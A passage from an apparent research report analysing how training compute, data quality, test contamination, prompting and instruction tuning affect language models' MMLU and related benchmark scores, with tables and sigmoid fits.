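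There is less evidence that question length explains which subjects rise above chance first. In *BnMMLU* (2025), a Bengali exam, every model made more errors on longer questions. But MMLU's high school history questions often quote a long document, and large models do very well on them, perhaps because the passage helps with the answer. Mathematics was among the harder subjects in Bengali too. Models averaged 55% on it, and 47% on advanced mathematics.

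Outside MMLU, Wei and colleagues found no kind of task that was clearly more likely to be emergent. Using their hand classification of the 210 BIG-Bench tasks, they compared the share of emergent tasks under each keyword that the tasks' creators had chosen. The highest shares belonged to analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, which surprised them because some of the first examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks. Most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, and a low share can mean either that models improve smoothly on the tasks or that no model can do them, since both count as not emergent.

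## How much compute separates chance, ordinary and expert scores

How far a model scores above chance in a subject does not show how it compares with people. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU with two human reference scores, 34.5% and 89.8%, which they obtained in very different ways.

### Where the human scores come from

The lower score was measured by testing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They had no special training in the subjects and got 34.5% of the questions right, only 9.5 points above chance. If a person knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, their expected score is 0.25 + 0.75p, so 34.5% corresponds to knowing about one answer in eight.

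The expert score on MMLU, 89.8%, is an estimate, not the result of experts taking the test. Hendrycks and colleagues looked up the 95th percentile scores on the real exams behind the questions. For the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the source of the professional medicine questions, that score is around 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess".

Two later papers, *Scaling Language Models* and Hoffmann et al., changed the label on the 89.8% figure to "average human expert performance". The figure is an average only across subjects. The people whose scores it uses were near the top of their own exams, so a typical expert would score lower.

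The expert score is also a composite of many specialists. A hypothetical doctor who scored 87% on nine medical and biological subjects and matched the Mechanical Turk workers on the other 48 would average 43% over all 57, about a point below the largest GPT-3.

An "average test-taker" is even harder to define. People who take the medical licensing exam have studied medicine for years, while those who take Advanced Placement psychology are in high school. Averaging their results would mix groups with little in common, and some subjects have no test-takers to average. For example, the moral scenarios questions come from a research dataset, and many virology questions come from a textbook.

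Human baselines on other language tests have similar problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that the baselines for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, are unreliable. The creators of four tasks had computed their own baselines, and SuperGLUE's creators tested people on the other six after a short training phase. In one baseline, only people who scored at least 65% in a qualifying round went on to the main task, which raises the human score.

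### Two exams with better human data

*GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and that skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. Chance is again 25%. The non-expert score is almost the same as the Mechanical Turk score on MMLU, but "ordinary" describes different people on the two exams, because the GPQA non-experts were skilled and could search for answers.

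Expert scores also fall at different points on the curve. GPQA's 65% is near the middle, where scores climb fast and it is easy to see when a model passes the experts, while MMLU's 89.8% is near the top, where scores barely climb. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on GPQA's 198 hardest questions with 96.3%, far above the experts, though models like this write out their reasoning before answering.

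*Scaling Language Models* compares the Gopher family with humans on the other exam, the reading test RACE. On the high-school version, Mechanical Turk workers scored 69.4%. RACE's creators put the human ceiling at 94.2%, counting only questions that were unambiguous and had a correct answer in the key. The 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher scored 30.6% and the 280-billion-parameter one 71.6%, so a 43-fold increase in compute took the family from just above chance to just above the workers. On the middle-school version, the largest Gopher scored 75.1%, below the workers' 85.1%.

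The compute needed to go from chance to an ordinary person's score depends heavily on how well ordinary people do. On MMLU they do badly, so a model passes them soon after it starts scoring above chance.

### Scores and compute of known models

The table lists models whose compute can be calculated, with the number of training tokens per parameter to show how each developer divided compute between training text and model size.

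| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2020 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 23 | 26.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 | 43.9% |
| Gopher, 7.1 billion | 2021 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 42 | 29.5% |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 2021 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 2022 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 19 | 67.6% |
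| BLOOM, 176 billion | 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2 | 30.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2023 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 290 | 46.2% |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 2024 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 290 | 69.4% |
| OLMo, 7 billion, April version | 2024 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 290 | 54.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1,900 | 66.6% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 210 | 79.8% |

The measured scores have a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The compute figures are estimates based on parameter and token counts. The estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assumes that Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the same number used in the estimate for the 8-billion-parameter version. The compute figures for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla come from Wei and colleagues.

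Differences in testing matter more than sampling error. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) warns that developers often produce MMLU scores in inconsistent ways. The Llama and OLMo scores in the table come from the OLMES paper, which used one procedure for every model. The BLOOM and Qwen1.5 scores come from the collection by Ruan and colleagues. Gopher and Chinchilla were tested under the same procedure, so their scores are the safest pair to compare.

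Between 1.9 × 10^22 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a range of 1.3 orders of magnitude, the amount of training compute does not determine whether a model beats the ordinary score of 34.5%, set by Mechanical Turk workers. StableLM 2, which appeared in an earlier table, scored 40.4% at the bottom of this range, while BLOOM scored below 34.5% at the top.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher overall with almost the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects, the same on two and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

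The main difference is in the tokens-per-parameter column. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts GPT-3 and Gopher at about one or two tokens per parameter, well below the 20 or so that minimize training loss for a given amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute would have had about 67 billion parameters and been trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. For Gopher's size to be optimal, it would have needed about 17 times as much compute and 5.9 trillion tokens.

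Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly changed tokenizer and a slightly different mixture of the same text. These changes may account for some of the 7.6 points.

### The distance within one family

The Gopher family is the best one for measuring the compute between these score levels, because all its models were trained on the same text and the small ones score slightly above chance. The sigmoid from the first section fits the family well. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, roughly the highest score possible given the errors in the exam, a curve through the two largest models has a steepness k of 1.64 and a midpoint c0 of 23.74. This curve predicts 25.6% and 26.5% for the two smallest models, which scored 25.7% and 27.3%.

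Solving the sigmoid for compute gives

log10 C = c0 − ln((m − r) / (A − r) − 1) / k

For the ordinary score, A is 0.345 and (0.95 − 0.25) / (0.345 − 0.25) is 7.37. Subtracting 1 leaves 6.37, whose natural logarithm is 1.85. Dividing by 1.64 gives 1.13, so log10 C is 22.61 and C is about 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

We count a model as above chance once it scores 27%, because a guesser would rarely score that high on the full exam. By the formula, models in this family reach 27% at 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP and the expert score at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Going from 27% to the ordinary score takes about 10 times as much compute, and going from the ordinary score to the expert score takes about another 460 times as much.

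The first of these numbers, for the ordinary score, is fairly solid, although no Gopher model scored between 29.5% and 60.0%. A straight line between those two points would give a slightly lower figure of 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The second, for the expert score, depends on extending the curve 1.5 orders of magnitude past the largest Gopher model, and it may be too low. At the compute of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the curve gives 85%, but that model scored 79.8%. Scores rise more slowly between the two Llama 3 models, and a sigmoid through them with the same ceiling reaches 89.8% only at about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The gap between the ordinary and expert scores could therefore be 2.7 or nearly 3.5 orders of magnitude of compute.

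### The distance across the best models of each date

The compute separating these score levels can also be estimated from only the top scorers in different years. In the table, these were the largest GPT-3 in 2020, Gopher in 2021, Chinchilla in 2022 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024. The second column below comes from a sigmoid with a 95% ceiling that passes through the GPT-3 and Llama 3 scores.

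| Score | Gopher family (FLOP) | Best model of each date (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, clearly above guessing | 3.9 × 10^21 | more than 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 34.5%, Mechanical Turk workers | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 89.8%, estimated expert | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Orders of magnitude from 27% to 89.8% | 3.7 | at most 3.1 |

The first entry in the second column is a bound taken from the data rather than from the curve. The curve predicts a score of 27% at 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, but the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 used twice that much compute and scored 26.0%.

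The historical record spans a smaller range of compute partly because it starts at a higher level. GPT-3's small models did worse than Gopher's at similar compute, so the best models of 2020 needed more compute to score above chance. After that, developers also improved their models in ways other than adding compute. Chinchilla used 1.8 times as much compute as the largest GPT-3 and scored 23.7 points higher. On Gopher's curve, the same gain takes 7.5 times as much compute. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text explains some of the difference, as do changes in the training data.

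A recent practice has the opposite effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the balance rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had about 1,900 tokens per parameter. It used more compute than Chinchilla but scored a point lower. Meta could presumably have scored higher by spending the same compute on a larger model. This practice moves later models to the right, and may be why the two columns are so close at the expert score.

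The second column only summarizes a few years and predicts individual models poorly. At Chinchilla's compute, its curve gives 51%, 17 points too low. A developer who wants to know how more compute will affect an existing recipe needs the within-family distance, because the other distance includes improvements that might not continue at the same pace. Epoch AI's scaled compute removes only the part due to balance.

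### Errors in the answer key

No model can reach 100% by knowledge alone, because some of MMLU's questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, 14 experts checked 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, tracing them to their original sources where possible, and sorted the faults into five types. The last column below shows how many points a perfectly informed test-taker would lose on the whole exam, assuming they guess at random when a question is unclear or has no right answer, and have an even chance of being marked correct when two options are right.

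| Fault | Estimated share of questions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 1.85 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 0.33 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 0.47 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 0.77 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 1.42 |
| All faults | 6.49% | 4.84 |

That puts the ceiling at about 95%. It would be 98.6% if only the wrong answers in the key lowered scores, and 93.5% if the test-taker got every faulty question wrong. Gopher's curve reaches 89.8% at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the 95% ceiling, 1.1 × 10^25 with the 98.6% ceiling and 2.8 × 10^25 with the 93.5% ceiling. The choice among these ceilings therefore matters less than which model family supplies the curve. A much lower ceiling would matter a great deal, since at 90% the same calculation gives about 10^27 FLOP.

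The error rate is an estimate from a sample. Professional law has 1,534 questions, more than a tenth of the exam, and the experts found faults in 18 of the 100 they checked. The subject contributes about 2 of the error rate's 6.49 percentage points. Eleven of the 18 faulty questions had more than one right answer, which is often a matter of legal judgement. *Are We Done with MMLU?* states that more than 9% of the examples are incorrect, but the counts in its table add up to 338 of 5,700, or 5.9%.

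The expert score also needs a correction. Hendrycks and colleagues took it from real exams, which presumably had sound answer keys. Under the assumptions in the table, someone who would get 89.8% on sound questions would get only about 86% on MMLU. On Gopher's curve, reaching 86% takes 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and reaching 89.8% takes two and a half times as much.

In the subjects with the most faulty questions, scores greatly understate what strong models know. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on those the experts had found sound. The largest Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on the full set and first on the sound questions.

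Some of these rescored results can't be right, however. GPT-4 scored 91% on all 131 human sexuality questions, which means about 12 mistakes, but only 43% on the sound ones. Even if all 12 mistakes fell among the 83 sound questions in the sample, GPT-4 would have got 86% of those right. The two scores must come from different runs or scoring methods, the kind of inconsistency that Mai and Liang complain about.

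### Saturation and undisclosed compute

Near the ceiling, large differences in compute produce small differences in score. On Gopher's curve, increasing compute tenfold adds about 4 points starting from the expert score and less than 2 starting from 93%. Going from 93% to 94% takes 2.7 times as much compute. A prompt change that raises a score from 93% to 94% would therefore look like nearly tripling the training compute.

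Testers have mostly dealt with this by changing exams. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MMLU-Pro and a small multilingual version of MMLU among its evaluations, but not the original MMLU. The best models of 2026 also do so well on GPQA that it no longer separates them clearly.

Training compute is also often unknown. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues considered only models with a known number of training tokens, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Developers of many stronger models publish neither parameter counts nor token counts. GPT-4's compute, for example, is known only from outside estimates. If such an estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the model's point moves along the compute axis by about half an order of magnitude, slightly further than the expert score moved across the three plausible ceilings.

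## How training data and leaked questions move scores off the compute trend

Even when a developer publishes a model's training compute, the figure can be a poor guide to the score. The best-known example is Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. Training it on 1 trillion tokens took

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (1.0 × 10^12) = 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP,

about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Du and colleagues attribute the result to more training tokens and better filtering of the data.

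LLaMA's compute saving over GPT-3 probably comes mostly from training on more tokens per parameter. LLaMA had 77 and GPT-3 had fewer than two. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which ignores text quality, gives almost the same expected loss for both models, 2.02 for LLaMA and 2.00 for GPT-3. Data quality and Meta's changes to the architecture therefore only need to account for LLaMA's slight lead.

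The ratio of tokens to parameters does not explain every gap, though. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and had 21 tokens per parameter, nearly the same as Chinchilla on both counts. It beat Chinchilla on all five commonsense tests with scores for both models, but trailed it by a few points on MMLU. *LLaMA* suggests that Meta used too few books and academic papers, 177 gigabytes in all, when the competing models had up to 2 terabytes of books. This is only a possible explanation, because the models also differed in other ways. To measure how much the text matters, researchers have to change only the text and keep the model and compute fixed.

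### Experiments that change only the text

In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face trained models with the same architecture and 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, or about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. They started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web pages. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and kept the pages that the classifier graded 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, which they called FineWeb-Edu.

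The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on the ARC science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for the model trained on FineWeb. At this level of compute, models usually score at chance when they must answer with a letter, so these were probably cloze scores. If so, practice with answer letters can't explain the gains. The MMLU gain is not large compared with the noise, because Penedo and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions per exam, giving each score a standard error of about 1.5 points.

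Another Hugging Face project supports the result. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu, from DCLM, and from two mixtures of them. DCLM is also filtered web text, but its developers trained their classifier on instruction-following data and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms.

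| Training text | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 37.5% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 36.2% |
| 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 37.0% | 56.0% | 62.2% | 38.5% |
| 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM | 36.5% | 53.2% | 61.4% | 39.9% |
| DCLM | 35.5% | 53.5% | 62.3% | 40.1% |

The four training texts rank in exactly opposite orders on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. All four models were trained with the same compute, so whether a model scores above or below the trend depends on the exam as well as the text.

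Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, chose web text that resembled exams. They converted more than 14,000 practice questions and a sample of 10 million documents into vectors, ranked the documents by their similarity to each question, and scored each document by its best rank for any question. They then trained a classifier to recognize the top tenth and used it to select text from the whole pool, after removing passages that overlapped with the test questions.

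Researchers trained over 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP and averaged accuracy over ten benchmarks, including MMLU. Models trained on DCLM's filtered text needed 2.1 times as much compute to match models trained on the text the researchers selected, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. The best share of text to keep was the top 3% at 10^20 FLOP and about 30% at 10^23 FLOP, so a filter that helps a small model can be too strict for a large one.

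The effect of training on textbook-style text written by language models is harder to assess, because the best-known evidence comes from finished models. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on such synthetic text. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports MMLU scores of 70.9% for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 68.4% for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion. Phi-3-mini's score is high for its size, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of synthetic text from that of filtering or later tuning.

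### A law for data mixtures

Testing every mixture of training data on a large model would mean training it many times. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) instead fits a law to small models. The law predicts losses from the mixture, then exam accuracy from the losses.

For the first step, they assume that all the training sources contain a few hidden components, such as factual recall and reasoning, in different proportions. Training divides the model's capacity among the components in whatever way lowers the total loss most. With some approximations, the loss on a validation text is then

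L = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^α_i × M^β_i)

Here M is the size of the model, s_i is the share of component i in the mixture, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The derivation also gives α = β / (β + 1). If β were 0.34, the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues found for model size, α would be 0.25. Doubling a component's share would then shrink its term by 16%, and doubling the model's size would shrink it by 21%.

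The second step is a sigmoid like the one Bhagia and colleagues used, but with many losses instead of one:

accuracy = c + a / (1 + exp(k · L + b))

L is now a list of losses on more than 200 validation texts, and k holds a weight for each. Li and colleagues use many losses because an exam such as MMLU draws on several skills, and no single loss captures them all. They fitted the weights to 80 checkpoints, and the predictions for 20 others were close. This is a lenient test because many sets of weights could fit equally well when there are more weights than checkpoints, and checkpoints from the same training run tend to resemble each other.

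Training a larger model is a better test. The researchers fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 150 million active parameters, then used it to choose the data mixture for the last 20 billion training tokens of a model with 1.2 billion active parameters. That model's weighted average over seven benchmarks was 53.2%, compared with 49.6% for a mixture that people had tuned directly on the large model.

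MMLU hardly contributed to the improvement. The large model scored 57.7% on it with the law's mixture, and between 56.6% and 57.9% with the four alternatives. Scores on HumanEval, the programming test, ranged from 35.3% to 45.1%. The two tests probably differ because changing the last 20 billion tokens can improve a skill such as programming but adds little to the broad knowledge a model accumulates over its whole training.

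### Expressing a data gain as compute

A gain from better data is a vertical move on the plot of score against compute. It is often more useful to ask how far to the right a model trained on the old data would have to go to reach the same score. If accuracy rises by s points with each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of d points is worth a factor of

10^(d/s)

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU. If accuracy rises 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap equals the gain from using 10^(7/15), or about 2.9, times as much compute.

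The factor depends on where the models are on the curve, because s is small near chance and near the ceiling. The table shows what 7 points are worth to the invented model family from the first section, which follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 95%:

| Score before the gain | Compute needed for 7 more points |
|---|---|
| 25.8% | 41 times as much |
| 28.3% | 6.8 times |
| 60.0% | 1.9 times |
| 82.2% | 4.0 times |
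| 91.7% | out of reach |

The same improvement in data could appear equivalent to using two or forty times the compute, depending on the score at which it is measured, so a multiplier quoted without that score is nearly meaningless.

Penedo and colleagues measured the effect of training data directly, without assuming a slope. Their model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while an identical model trained on Matrix, the next-best dataset for MMLU, needed about 300 billion tokens. Matrix therefore took nearly 8 times as much compute, 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP compared with 3.9 × 10^20. This ratio probably overstates the gain from better data, because a 1.71-billion-parameter model is far too small for the best balance with 300 billion tokens. A developer with that much compute could have trained a larger model on Matrix and reached 33.6% with less compute.

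Scores still rise with compute among models that share a recipe, so compute remains a good axis for comparing them. Models trained on different data need a separate curve for each recipe, and the distance between the curves is the compute multiplier.

### Detecting leaked questions

The multiplier is misleading if the score improved because of contamination, where the training data included the exam's own questions or answers. Ben Allal and colleagues checked their mathematical web text for runs of 13 words or tokens that also appear in MMLU and two mathematics tests, and removed documents with enough overlap. This method catches copies but misses paraphrases and translations.

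Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to test the model. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) checks for contamination using the order of the questions. A model that was not trained on an exam file should assign its published order no higher probability than a shuffled one, unless the order itself has a pattern. The paper applies the test to MMLU's files with models including Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia. It excludes files that gave a positive result for GPT-2, because OpenAI released that model before MMLU existed. The method is suited to detecting training on a whole file, but it would probably miss questions scattered over many web pages.

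Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three other methods on six models. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject, and flagged a question if the results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The flagged questions are available online, so they could have leaked into training data, but the search doesn't show that any developer trained on them.

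They also hid one wrong option in each question and asked the models to write it out. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of memorization because wrong options are hard to guess, although some are predictable from the other three. In a similar test, the models correctly filled in a missing word from the question 47.4% of the time. That is weaker evidence, because models can often guess the word from the rest of the sentence.

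Finally, Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 questions in two ways, by paraphrasing them and by describing the key terms instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% and 54.5%. The results for single models are erratic:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Key terms described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
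| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reasoning model, so a score near chance suggests the researchers' program misread its answers. The drops for Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 are large enough to take seriously, but rewording can also make a question harder or change its meaning.

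### Rewritten and newly collected exams

A new exam avoids the need to prove leakage, because its questions are less likely to be in the training data. Zhao, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research built MMLU-CF from 2.7 million multiple-choice questions collected from over 3,000 websites. They selected questions that were harder on average than MMLU's, reworded them and shuffled the options. Half the time, they also replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They published 10,000 questions and kept another 10,000 secret, so that a growing gap between scores on the two sets would reveal leakage.

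GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF. The 14.6-point drop sounds like a measure of contamination, but the researchers' own tests show that most of it has other possible causes:

| Exam | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| New questions, original wording | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| New questions, reworded and shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
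| Also with "None of the other choices" | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

Rewording and shuffling, which shouldn't make a question harder, lowered each model's score by only 2 or 3 points. The "none" option lowered scores by 4 or 5 points, but it does make questions harder. The score difference between MMLU and the new questions reflects both any leakage and the difference in difficulty. The clearest sign of leaked MMLU questions is that the same changes lowered GPT-4o's score more on MMLU than on the new exam.

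The table lists Meta's instruction-tuned models, whose compute is known and can be used to check whether the ranking by compute holds. The compute figures cover pretraining only.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3% | 39.4% | 5.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 54.8% | 42.8% | 12.0 |
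| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 68.4% | 57.3% | 11.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% | 52.2% | 16.7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 |

The model with more compute still does better within each family, but the order changes between families. The small Llama 3 and the large Llama 2 used similar compute and tied on MMLU, but the small Llama 3 is 5 points ahead on the new exam. If its MMLU score had depended more on leaked questions than Llama 2's did, it should have fallen behind. However, the new questions also came from public websites, and a later model is more likely to have seen the originals.

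Drops for other models are less reliable because the MMLU scores come from different procedures. The smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 24.1% on a corrected version of MMLU and 41.9% on the supposedly harder MMLU-CF, which makes sense only if the testing conditions differed.

### More knowledge or better preparation

Better data can raise a model's score by teaching it more about the subjects or by preparing it for the exam, as training on the test task does.

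Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 beat a Qwen2.5 model of the same size by 4.9 points on MMLU but by only 1.4 on MMLU-CF, which uses new questions. The smaller lead suggests that Phi-4's training prepared it somewhat for MMLU in particular. Its synthetic training text may have resembled MMLU's questions more closely than the new ones, though a single pair of models can't establish that.

The FineWeb-Edu results look more like a gain in knowledge. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better than the FineWeb model at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, and worse at predicting social media and general web pages. The filter also cut the share of pages about business, finance and law, which someone selecting text just to pass the exam would be unlikely to do, because professional law alone makes up more than a tenth of MMLU. Still, Penedo and colleagues chose the cutoff of 3 partly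 by looking at exam scores, so the exams did influence the data.

Mizrahi and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects. Besides selecting training text that resembled their ten benchmarks, they selected text using 39 other benchmarks and tested the resulting models on the original ten. The models trained on this second selection matched or beat those trained on standard filtered text. Much of the gain therefore did not depend on targeting the exam. Targeting the ten benchmarks gave the highest scores on them but weakened broader abilities. As a result, a compute multiplier measured on the targeted exams overstates how much compute the same data would save on other tasks.

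## How prompting, instruction tuning and reasoning shift the curve

Like better training text, a change in how a model answers can raise its score without extra compute. Developers can ask a model to reason in writing before it answers, tune it to follow instructions after pretraining, or train it to reason at length. Each method can change the compute-score curve in one of three ways. The curve can move left, so that every model scores what a model with more compute used to score. It can move up, so that large models score above the old ceiling. Or it can steepen, so that large models improve while small ones stay the same or score lower.

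In a sigmoid, these are changes to the midpoint, the ceiling and the steepness. Take an invented family with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 75%, a midpoint at 10^24 FLOP and a steepness of 1.5. The last three columns give the change in its score, in points:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Original score | Midpoint half an order of magnitude lower | Ceiling raised to 90% | Steepness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
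| 10^22 | 27.4% | +2.4 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| 10^23 | 34.1% | +6.9 | +2.7 | −6.7 |
| 10^24 | 50.0% | +9.0 | +7.5 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 65.9% | +4.4 | +12.3 | +6.7 |
| 10^26 | 72.6% | +1.2 | +14.3 | +2.2 |

Measuring the gain on one model isn't enough to tell how the curve changed. At 10^24 FLOP, a left shift and a higher ceiling look almost the same. Across several model sizes, a gain that shrinks near the top suggests a left shift, a gain that keeps growing suggests a higher ceiling, and losses among the small models suggest a steeper curve.

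### The thresholds of 2022

Wei and colleagues called a method emergent if it had no effect or did harm below some scale and helped above it. Chain of thought met this definition. Writing out their reasoning improved the scores of Google's LaMDA models on mathematical word problems only from about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions that take several steps, the threshold for PaLM was 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

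Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, followed the same pattern. On tasks left out of the tuning, it lowered the scores of models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less (up to 8 billion parameters) and raised scores only at about 10^23 FLOP. On this evidence, both methods steepened the curve.

Neither threshold was precise. The first model that instruction tuning helped used more than ten times as much training compute as the models it harmed. Wei and colleagues also noted that another team soon got smaller models of a different design, called T5, to follow instructions.

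In their survey, LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out their working for eight-digit addition began to benefit from it at about 9 × 10^19 FLOP of training compute, over 1,000 times less than word problems required. A small model can therefore use written steps if the task is simple enough and it has been trained to write them.

### Small models after 2022

Later small models benefited from chain of thought below both the parameter and compute thresholds. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared chain of thought with direct answers on 14 models. With solved examples in the prompt, chain of thought raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's score from 42.8% to 49.0% on MMLU and from 7.7% to 29.0% on GSM8K. This model has about a tenth as many parameters as the LaMDA model that first benefited. Its training compute, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, is only slightly below the old threshold,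 so the result is stronger evidence against a parameter threshold than against a compute threshold.

The best way to measure the effect of instruction tuning is to compare tuned and untuned versions of one model. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for both versions of Llama 3 on the MMLU-Pro exam. Tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 35.4% to 41.0% and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 52.8% to 56.2%. The smaller model gained more, the reverse of the 2022 result.

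Meta trained both sizes on about the same amount of text, so the larger model took 8.75 times as much compute, and the untuned scores rise by about 18 points per order of magnitude. At that rate, tuning raised scores about as much as training with 2 times the compute for the small model and 1.5 times for the large one. Tuning therefore appears to shift the curve left, although two sizes from one family are weak evidence. In the large model, tuning added 8.6 points in engineering and 4.9 in law, but lowered scores by about a point in history and psychology.

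### What written reasoning adds on exams

Wang and colleagues designed MMLU-Pro to require more reasoning than MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. They gave the MMLU questions to eight small models and dropped the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They then added science problems from a website and two other test sets, and had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, 83% of them with ten options, so random guessing scores a little over 10%.

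The table shows results from Sprague and colleagues, with solved examples in the prompt. The gains are in points.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning | Gain | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 42.8% | 49.0% | 6.2 | 20.4% | 21.5% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.3% | 71.7% | 2.4 | 38.0% | 44.7% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 83.7% | 84.3% | 0.6 | 55.1% | 64.4% | 9.3 |
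| Qwen2, 7 billion | 68.6% | 69.9% | 1.3 | 39.0% | 46.6% | 7.6 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 81.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 | 51.6% | 62.5% | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.8% | 82.3% | 4.5 | 45.0% | 63.0% | 18.0 |

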